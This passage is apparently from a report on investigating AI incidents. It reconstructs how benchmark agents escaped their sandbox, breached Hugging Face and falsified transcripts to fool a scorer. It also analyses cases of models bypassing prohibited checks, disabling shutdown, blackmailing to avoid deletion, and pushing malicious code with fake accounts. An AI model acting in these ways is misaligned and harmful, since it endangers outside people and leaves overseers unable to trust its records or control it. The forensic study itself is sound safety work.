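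Correcting the timestamps is mostly arithmetic. In the financial assistant's case, the engineer found that the firm's clock was 0.4 seconds fast and the bank's 2 seconds slow. If the firm logged the approval at 14:07:03.1 and the bank logged the transfer at 14:07:01.9, the corrected times are 14:07:02.7 and 14:07:03.9, so the approval came first by 1.2 seconds. But if each correction could be wrong by a second, the corrected times don't establish the order, and the investigator needs a link between the two records. If the bank's entry contains a reference number that the firm's software creates only on approval, the approval must have come first.

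The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same problems on a far larger scale.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

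The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. But they found that they could leave messages on Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, and reach the internet through it. Agents with impossible tasks used the resulting message board to look for ways to cheat. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the test. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories.

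Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, matching credentials suggested that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for six days over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. The investigators' software found about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages in the entries. The investigators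 had no messages from the earlier board, so their reconstruction effectively starts on 7 July.

### Dating the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them, so Wijk and colleagues had to work them out from the transcripts' contents.

Agents sometimes learned the real time while they worked, for example by asking the computer for the date. The investigators' software found these moments and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

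$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

For instance, if step 200 took place at 14:00 and step 260 at 14:10, the formula puts step 230 at 14:05. It assumes every step takes equally long. If one command soon after step 200 took eight minutes and the other steps shared the remaining two, step 230 happened at about 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 such trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to estimate. The trials do not test the long stretches without a known time, or the beginnings and ends of runs.

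OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For ten of them, the software had read a time from the transcript, and those times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were tested, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share this accurate runs from 69% to 100%, so the result is compatible with nearly a third of such estimates being off by more than a few minutes.

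Timing errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a five-day attack whose main stages were hours apart, but they matter more for deciding which agent did something first. Wijk and colleagues credit one agent with the first widely shared method of falsifying records, but at least three others seem to have managed it somewhat earlier. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate times could explain this.

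### Linking messages to runs

An entry on the message board shows what an agent posted, but not what it was doing or why. For that, an investigator has to find the run that produced the entry. The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and usually included these names in their messages. But many agents had identical tasks, and nothing stopped one from using another's name. Some agents noticed this problem, and on the last day 19 of them published keys for signing messages cryptographically. A search found 429 validly signed messages, less than 1% of the total.

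Wijk and colleagues therefore searched the transcripts for the action that created each message. The search also showed which agents had read the message and what they did next. This helps establish the order of events, because a message must be written before it can be read.

Transcripts and board entries record slightly different things. The investigators built a second database of messages from the transcripts, and it contained about 110,000, far more than the board did. Some were duplicates, but the investigators think most of the excess were messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Counting from the transcripts alone would have overstated how much the agents communicated. Similarly, the financial assistant's transcript may contain an order that the bank never executed.

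### Measuring what is missing

At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much these covered, they picked random messages from the board and tried to find who wrote each one. They succeeded for only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, and OpenAI later found 6. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

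For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, which returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This added about a thousand transcripts and changed how the investigators understood what they had already read. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was part of the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. The investigators had previously thought it was a stage of some joint project. They also discovered that some of the transcripts contained falsified records.

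They then repeated the test on the larger set with 100 random messages, leaving out the file fragments. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the origin of each:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(The report's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, probably because it counts one message twice.) Some of the six came from agents whose transcripts ended too early, and others came from a period that a container reset had wiped. A container is the isolated software environment in which an agent works, and the reset returned both the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state. The messages stayed on the board, and one agent was puzzled to find some that it did not remember sending.

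A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the other messages. Suppose that the agents in the dataset wrote a share $p$ of all the messages. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which a sample of 100 would contain 99 or more of their messages only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{100} + 100\,p^{99}(1-p) = 0.025.$$

The solution is about 0.946. For the upper end, the chance of 99 or fewer must be 2.5%, so $1 - p^{100} = 0.025$ and $p$ is about 0.9997. The agents in the dataset therefore wrote between 94.6% and 99.97% of the messages. The same calculation for the 93 exact matches gives a range of 86% to 97% for the share of messages that the transcripts show an agent writing.

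Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that a bit over 90% of that activity is on record. The sample alone does not quite support the first figure. The second is well supported, since a separate estimate based on how long the resets lasted suggests that they erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

Even a small gap could contain something important. One percent of 63,000 messages is 630, and a single post by one agent gave all the others working credentials for Hugging Face.

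The sample also came from the board, so it misses activity that never reached the board. The agents passed messages and files elsewhere too, including through Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on its package server, but that figure excludes communication outside the server. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without mentioning the board would be absent from both the board and the final set of transcripts. A good way to look for such agents is to draw 100 actions at random from Hugging Face's log of the attack and try to find each one in a transcript.

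### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent had falsified, so the record does not match what happened. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the investigators received transcripts with the falsified entries.

All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They argue that if agents had hidden something on a large scale, there would probably be signs of intermediate attempts, and they saw none. This is fairly persuasive, because the agents announced each advance on the board. But the search that produced the figure of 96 missed several obvious cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so it may well have missed subtler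 ones.

OpenAI's account is more reassuring: none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received. Neither report establishes whether they do, though Wijk and colleagues had guessed that a grader would read transcripts like theirs.

To detect a falsified tool call, an investigator needs a record from a system the agent did not control. If a transcript shows an agent printing a harmless line of text, but another company's server logged a request from the same container, the server's log is the better evidence.

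### Comparing independent accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed an attack by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the total as 17,613 and sorts the actions into about 6,280 groups.

The timeline below combines this log with the other two accounts.

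| Time (UTC) | Event | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board | Transcripts and board; OpenAI gives the same day |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face's log begins, with the agents still inside a third party's sandbox | Hugging Face; Wijk and colleagues also date the break-in there to that morning |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online | Transcripts; OpenAI gives the same day but a different number of credentials |
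| 11 July, about 04:40 | Agents get a Hugging Face server to disclose its files | Transcripts; OpenAI gives the same day |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems | Transcripts; OpenAI gives the same day |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once | Transcripts only; Wijk and colleagues do not know why |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | All three |

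Agreement between accounts is stronger evidence when they rest on separate sources. Wijk and colleagues got their transcripts from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, so the two accounts could easily share a mistake. Wijk and colleagues also took some technical details of the intrusion from timelines published by OpenAI and Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already analysed its log before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. The busiest day in that log was the third, 11 July, which is also when traffic on the message board peaked. Because one record comes from the attacking side and the other from the target, the matching peaks are good evidence that both describe the same events.

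The accounts disagree about the credentials the agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two that worked, while OpenAI writes that it found 14 in a public dataset. The numbers may refer to different things, such as the credentials the agent had tested and all those in the dataset. The agent's transcript should resolve the discrepancy. The two reports also differ over what the agents mainly hoped to gain from Hugging Face, which cannot be determined from a sequence of events.

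Figures that look comparable sometimes measure different things. Hugging Face counted actions, Wijk and colleagues counted agents, and OpenAI counted compromised workers, so investigators cannot use one of these totals to confirm another.

In September, outsiders with no access to either company added a fourth account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which relies entirely on traces that the agents left in public. It reports many behaviours that nobody had described before, including that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work. OpenAI had written in August that agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform, and the outside researchers add that the agents searched it for information about their test. Public traces are a useful check because neither company chose them, but they are a biased sample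 because they include only what the agents left in the open and did not manage to remove.

A smaller case from October 2026 is easier to use as a model. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an outside evaluation of whether AI models behave as intended, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data.

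The owner of a website can check a statement like that against its server logs, which normally show what each visitor requested and whether the site returned it. The logs do not show what instructions the agents had, or which attempts failed before they reached the site. Those details would be in the transcripts of the test. An examiner with both sets of records should match them in both directions:

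- Every suspicious request in the server logs should have a matching tool call in a transcript. If one has none, a transcript may be missing or falsified, or the request may have come from an unrelated visitor.
- Every tool call aimed at the website should have a matching request in the server logs. If one has none, the request may have failed on the way, or the server may not have logged it.

With only three events, people could do this by hand. For the Hugging Face breach, they could not.

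### AI systems as analysts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts run to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or about 40 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. Safety filters against hacking hindered the work at first because the evidence contained so much hacking, and OpenAI had to switch them off.

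The analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, of which only 3 to 6 were real. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. About 20% of the agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, and around half under a looser one.

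More worryingly, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved of the change.

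About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have. They also worried that reading so many messages between cooperating agents might encourage the analysts to side with the agents. The investigators read many board messages themselves, but the analysts had picked out most of the transcript passages they read, so a biased analyst could have influenced which evidence they saw.

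Hugging Face used a different model, the openly available GLM 5.2, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The same bias is therefore less likely to have affected both reconstructions, although two models can still make similar mistakes.

It would be a poor response to give up on AI analysts, because the alternative for an incident of this size is to leave most of the evidence unread. But an examiner who relies on them should be able to show how well they worked. These checks would apply to any reconstruction:

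1. Give the analysts copies of the evidence and no means of changing the originals or contacting anyone outside. The evidence may contain instructions aimed at AI agents, as the Hugging Face message board did.
2. Use at least one model from a developer with no stake in the outcome, and have people examine every important point on which the models disagree.
3. Require the file, the position and the exact words behind every claim, and have ordinary software confirm that the words are there. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence.
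4. Have people find some relevant events by hand, without telling the analysts, and count how many of these the analysts find. If they find 45 out of 50, the exact 95% interval for their success rate is 78% to 97%.
5. Read a random sample of what the analysts passed over. Suppose they set aside 98,000 passages as irrelevant, and people read 300 of these and find nothing. There could still be about 980 relevant passages among the rest, at 95% confidence, so a clean sample is weak evidence that a rare event never happened.
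6. Search the timeline for impossible sequences, such as a reply that comes before its question. One of the searches in the Hugging Face case dated a falsified record to before the message board existed, which led the investigators to conclude that either the date or the classification was wrong.
7. Merge categories that the analysts cannot tell apart. Wijk and colleagues did this with tampering with transcripts and deceiving the scorer, after finding that their classifier confused the two.
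8. Keep the analysts' instructions, model versions and full output with the rest of the evidence, so that another examiner can repeat the work, and mark every finding in the report that no person has checked against the original record.

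## Testing why the system behaved as it did

A timeline might show that the financial assistant recommended the fraudulent product a few seconds after receiving a document that praised it, but the document may not have caused the recommendation. The same sequence would appear if the system prompt instructed the assistant to promote products with high fees, or if someone had poisoned the fine-tuning data. To tell these explanations apart, an examiner works out how the system would behave if each one were true, then runs the system to see which it matches.

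| Possible cause | Result that would point to it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault, in the scaffolding or on the provider's servers | The same input and weights behave normally on software known to work | Scaffolding code and logs, or the provider's servers |
| Bad instructions | Harm falls when the examiner removes a line of the system prompt | System prompt; working copy of the right version |
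| Malicious input | Harm falls when the examiner removes the attacker's text | Full input; working copy of the right version |
| Corrupted retrieval | Harm falls when the examiner restores the original document | Retrieval store and its edit history; working copy of the right version |
| Poisoned training data | Harm falls when the provider retrains the model without the suspect examples | Weights and training data |
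| Disposition learned in training | The behaviour recurs in many different situations and follows a pattern | Working copy of the right version; training records to find the origin |
| Correctly working model that was simply wrong | None of the other tests changes the rate of harm much | All of the above |

The last diagnosis works by elimination, so it is only as good as the tests that came before it.

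Several of these tests need access to the right model version but not to its weights. The firm can run them through the provider's ordinary service while the provider still offers that version. A regulator with black-box access has weaker methods, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list: sending the system test prompts, analysing its outputs statistically, and training a substitute model to imitate it. An examiner can inspect the substitute's internal workings, but the substitute may give the same answers as the original for different reasons, and nobody has worked out how to state the uncertainty this adds.

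### Counterfactual replay

In a counterfactual replay, the examiner runs the system again in the incident's conditions with one factor changed. To test the suspect document, the examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild the model's full input from the logs and confirm that the document was in it.
2. Decide what counts as harm before running anything, for example recommending the fraudulent product or placing a trade without the client's approval.
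3. Replace the real tools with simulated ones, so that no replay moves money.
4. Run the original input 200 times, then run it another 200 times with a harmless document of similar length in place of the suspect one.
5. Have someone classify the results without knowing which input produced each.

Suppose harm occurs in 24 of the 200 replays with the document and 2 of the 200 without it. The rates are $p_1 = 12\%$ and $p_0 = 1\%$, so the risk ratio is 12. The excess fraction is the share of the harm that disappears along with the document:

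$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.12 - 0.01}{0.12} \approx 92\%.$$

At these rates, 1,000 runs with the document would produce about 120 harmful ones, and 1,000 without it about 10. If all 10 would also have been harmful with the document, the other 110 of the 120 would not have been harmful without it. If the document would have prevented some of the 10, perhaps because its odd wording triggered a safeguard, that number is higher than 110. The excess fraction is therefore the minimum share of harmful runs in which the document made the difference.

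The excess fraction is also an imprecise estimate, because the second group had only two harmful replays. A standard approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 2.9 to 50, which corresponds to an excess fraction between 65% and 98%.

These figures describe replays. They bear on the actual transaction only under some assumptions:

- The document was in the model's input that day.
- The replays used the same model version, settings and surrounding text.
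- Swapping the document changed nothing else that mattered.
- The simulated tools returned roughly what the real ones would have.
- The incident resembled the harmful replays in general.

If all of these hold, there is at least a 92% chance, subject to sampling error, that the transaction would not have happened without the document. The transcript may justify raising or lowering that figure. The document very probably mattered if the assistant quoted an invented rate of return that appears nowhere else, but 92% is too high if the assistant gave reasons that don't appear in the document.

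Rare behaviours are much harder to test. If the assistant misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 200 replays all look normal is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 82\%.$$

An examiner would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and many more to measure what affects it.

An examiner can reduce the number of replays needed by resampling, which means restarting the run from a later point in the transcript and letting the model continue many times. Suppose the assistant recommends the product in 1 run out of 50 and places an unapproved trade in 1 out of 20 of those runs. The whole sequence happens once in 1,000 runs, but 200 replays that start just after the recommendation should contain about ten trades. But these replays test only the last step. The model may also misbehave in them partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour for it to continue,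 as Anthropic points out in its assessment of the four break-ins by Claude models.

One of those break-ins shows how a single run can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is. An internal research model had attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic's researchers resampled up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name and details with fictitious ones, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Evidence that the company was real therefore affected whether the model stopped, but its stopping in the original run was mostly chance.

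### Instructions and servers

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X. A few days later, xAI traced the replies to a change, live for about 16 hours, in the software that supplied the bot's instructions. Its engineers had removed parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the replies. They blamed several lines, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

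Ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and running it again, is a good way to find faulty instructions. xAI went further and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which ablation alone can't establish. Ablation can show that Grok would not have written the replies without those lines, but another model given the same lines might not have written similar replies. Testing the claim would require giving the instructions to several models. xAI also published no rates for the behaviour, so outsiders could not calculate how much of it each line explained.

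Removing one line of the prompt at a time can also miss causes. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, and an examiner could wrongly rule out both. Adding each suspect line on its own to a clean prompt would show that either is enough.

When trouble begins soon after an update, investigators can test whether the update caused it by running the same inputs through the old and new versions. The comparison has to include the software that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, although its weights had not changed. One bug sent requests to servers configured for longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.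 The third, in a compiler, could make the software drop the most probable token when choosing the next one.

The bugs overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not catch them, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. An examiner who ran the preserved weights on a healthy server would have found nothing wrong. That result would have pointed to the servers, but only if the examiner knew that the original answers had come from the same weights. If a firm logs which server or region handled each request, an examiner can check whether the bad answers came mostly from particular servers or regions.

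### Causes in the training data

A provider that suspects poisoned training data can search it for examples that promote the fraudulent product. This will miss examples that have the same effect without naming the product. Training-data attribution looks for influence instead of matching words. One form of it, the influence function, estimates how the model would differ if one example had been missing, without retraining it. For a model trained on $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss on the harmful output $y$ by roughly

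$$\Delta L(y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The loss $L$ measures how improbable a piece of text is under the model. Each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means removing $z$ would make the harmful output less likely, so $z$ contributed to it.

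For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so the software has to approximate it, and its ranking is best treated as a list of leads. The provider can confirm a lead by removing the suspect examples, repeating the fine-tuning and running the replays again. This is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but seldom for the original training of a large model.

Suppose the provider does this for the financial assistant and runs 200 replays in each of four conditions. The first row repeats the earlier numbers.

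| | Suspect document present | Suspect document absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model as deployed | 24 harmful | 2 harmful |
| Model retrained without the suspect examples | 3 harmful | 2 harmful |

Neither the document nor the fine-tuning examples alone raise the rate of harm much, but together they raise it from about 1% to 12%. The firm could fill in only the first row, and would reasonably blame the document. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version of the case, the suspect entry alone did not reproduce the behaviour. The second row shows how a document can fail to reproduce the behaviour alone but still contribute to it.

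The excess fraction is 92% for the document and 88% for the fine-tuning examples. These fractions add up to 180% because most of the harm depended on both, so removing either would have prevented it. Excess fractions therefore don't show how the firm and the provider should divide the blame.

### Mistakes and misalignment

Sometimes every document and instruction is in order and the model still does something its user plainly did not want. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, introduces a paper on what it calls model forensics, which means investigating why a model took a harmful action. It separates mistakes, where the model caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the model "knew it violated user intent" and went ahead. The distinction affects the remedy. If a coding agent deleted its monitoring software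 out of confusion, a filter that blocks destructive commands until someone approves them may be enough, but an agent that was evading oversight would probably find a way round the filter.

In one of the paper's case studies, the researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a small coding job. It had to set up an automatic check that runs whenever someone saves changes to a project, then add a marker file and save that file. The project already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could fix all the errors or bypass the check, but its instructions prohibited bypassing it. Kimi bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

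The researchers did not simply accept these remarks as the explanation. They tested it in two stages:

1. **Was it a mistake?** If Kimi was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.
2. **Was it misalignment?** If Kimi knew that the developer would object, it might try to hide the shortcut. The researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut. It did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

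They concluded that Kimi was lazy, meaning that effort drove its behaviour, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the second test could have failed for other reasons, such as Kimi suspecting a test or finding the choice confusing. The test also does not match the definition of misalignment, which depends on whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The test checks for concealment, but an agent could know that the user would object and make no effort to hide what it had done.

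The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was about to be deleted and blackmailed the people responsible in 86% of runs. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its goals, and without that sentence the rate fell to 18%. By the excess-fraction formula, the sentence accounts for at least 79% of the blackmail. It doesn't explain the remaining 18% rate, which is still high. The cases were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so they are little help in estimating how often an examiner should expect one.

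### Can behaviour reveal a motive?

A serious objection to all such work is that many different motives could produce the same action. The post raises this objection itself, and adds that some of these motives may be unfamiliar to humans. Claude Opus 4.5 once made up web search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company, but on closer inspection, the model had treated the claims as a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore.

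The post's main reply is that two motives may lead to the same action in one situation but different actions in another. An examiner can create the second situation and see what the system does, as the researchers did by varying the number of errors in Kimi's project.

Explanations of the attack on Hugging Face could be tested in the same way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the attack's goal as stealing solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation is more convincing, because the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board, so a stolen answer key would have been little use. They held back because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. If Wijk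 and colleagues are right, most replayed agents that learn at the start that the scorer checks only the flag should submit one and leave Hugging Face alone. If they attack anyway, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

A second reply is to use a less demanding definition of "motive". A model may not have stable, human-like reasons. One part of the model could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The post therefore defines a motive as a simple factor that helps predict what the model does across many situations. On this definition, it is true that Kimi avoids work, whatever happens inside it.

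These replies are good enough for choosing a remedy, since the remedy depends on what the model will do next. They give less support to a finding that a model "intended" harm. Examiners can also test only the motives they have thought of, and they get most of their ideas from the chain of thought, which may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. According to the post, this problem is likely to get worse, because a capable misaligned model would tend to choose actions that also have an innocent explanation.

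### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The largest published set of replays after an incident concerns AISI's hacking exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI discovered the problem on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, and planted instructions for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

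In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. This suggests that it mistook real people for fictional ones. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the scaffolding periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits, each stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

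After about four edits on average, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples (exact 95% interval: 3% to 31%).

Correcting the supposed mistake changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the mistake can't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model was engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish its task. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring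 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

Anthropic reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after studying a different incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. When separate copies of the model were shown each tool result on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, so a simple lack of ability does not explain its behaviour.

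The PyPI replays also give some reason to be cautious about AISI's result. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how long the reminder appeared before the next action.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
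| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same words had less than half the effect when only three turns separated them from the action. AISI's edits were in a long summary, and their influence could fade over the up to 50 turns that followed. The edits did not stop the attack from that position, but the same information might have done so elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's tests, a single line in the latest tool result, saying the host was live on the public internet, ended uploads by the original route, though in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. An examiner who finds that an edit has no effect should try it in other positions before ruling out the cause.

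To find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to one transcript, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or below for the other four models. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. Claude Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A low attack rate can therefore mean that a model respects its limits or only that practical obstacles stopped it.

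The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Better training may explain this, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, which published its own assessment the same day, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about which explanation is right for the newer ones. AISI's position is safer on this evidence, because training and suspicion changed together and comparing versions can't separate their effects. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, which was true.

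AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

### Reading the model's internal activity

In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company based this explanation on the chain of thought, and withdrew it in September as too strong a claim about what the model believed. A tool that could read the model's internal activity directly seems like the natural way to settle such questions.

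Anthropic tried two interpretability methods on the PyPI transcript, both of which require white-box access. A natural language autoencoder translates activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, into a paragraph of English. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down. But to judge how strongly the first result supports this, an examiner would need to know how often the autoencoder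 also suggests that an environment is real when it is simulated.

The autoencoder also described 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic calls the evidence from both tools weak, and says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is odd after July, and the follow-up answers were unreliable too. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of cases normally and 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply. The replays are better evidence about causes, because they compare the model's behaviour under different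 conditions and do not rely on its account of itself.

Anthropic gives more weight to a concept when it appears in the output of both tools, but still finds that output hard to interpret with confidence. For now, an examiner can use such tools for leads. If the autoencoder's output mentioned sales commissions whenever the financial assistant recommended the fraudulent product, the examiner would have reason to search the prompt and the fine-tuning data for mentions of commissions, remove any they found, and replay the run.

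### Where a disposition came from

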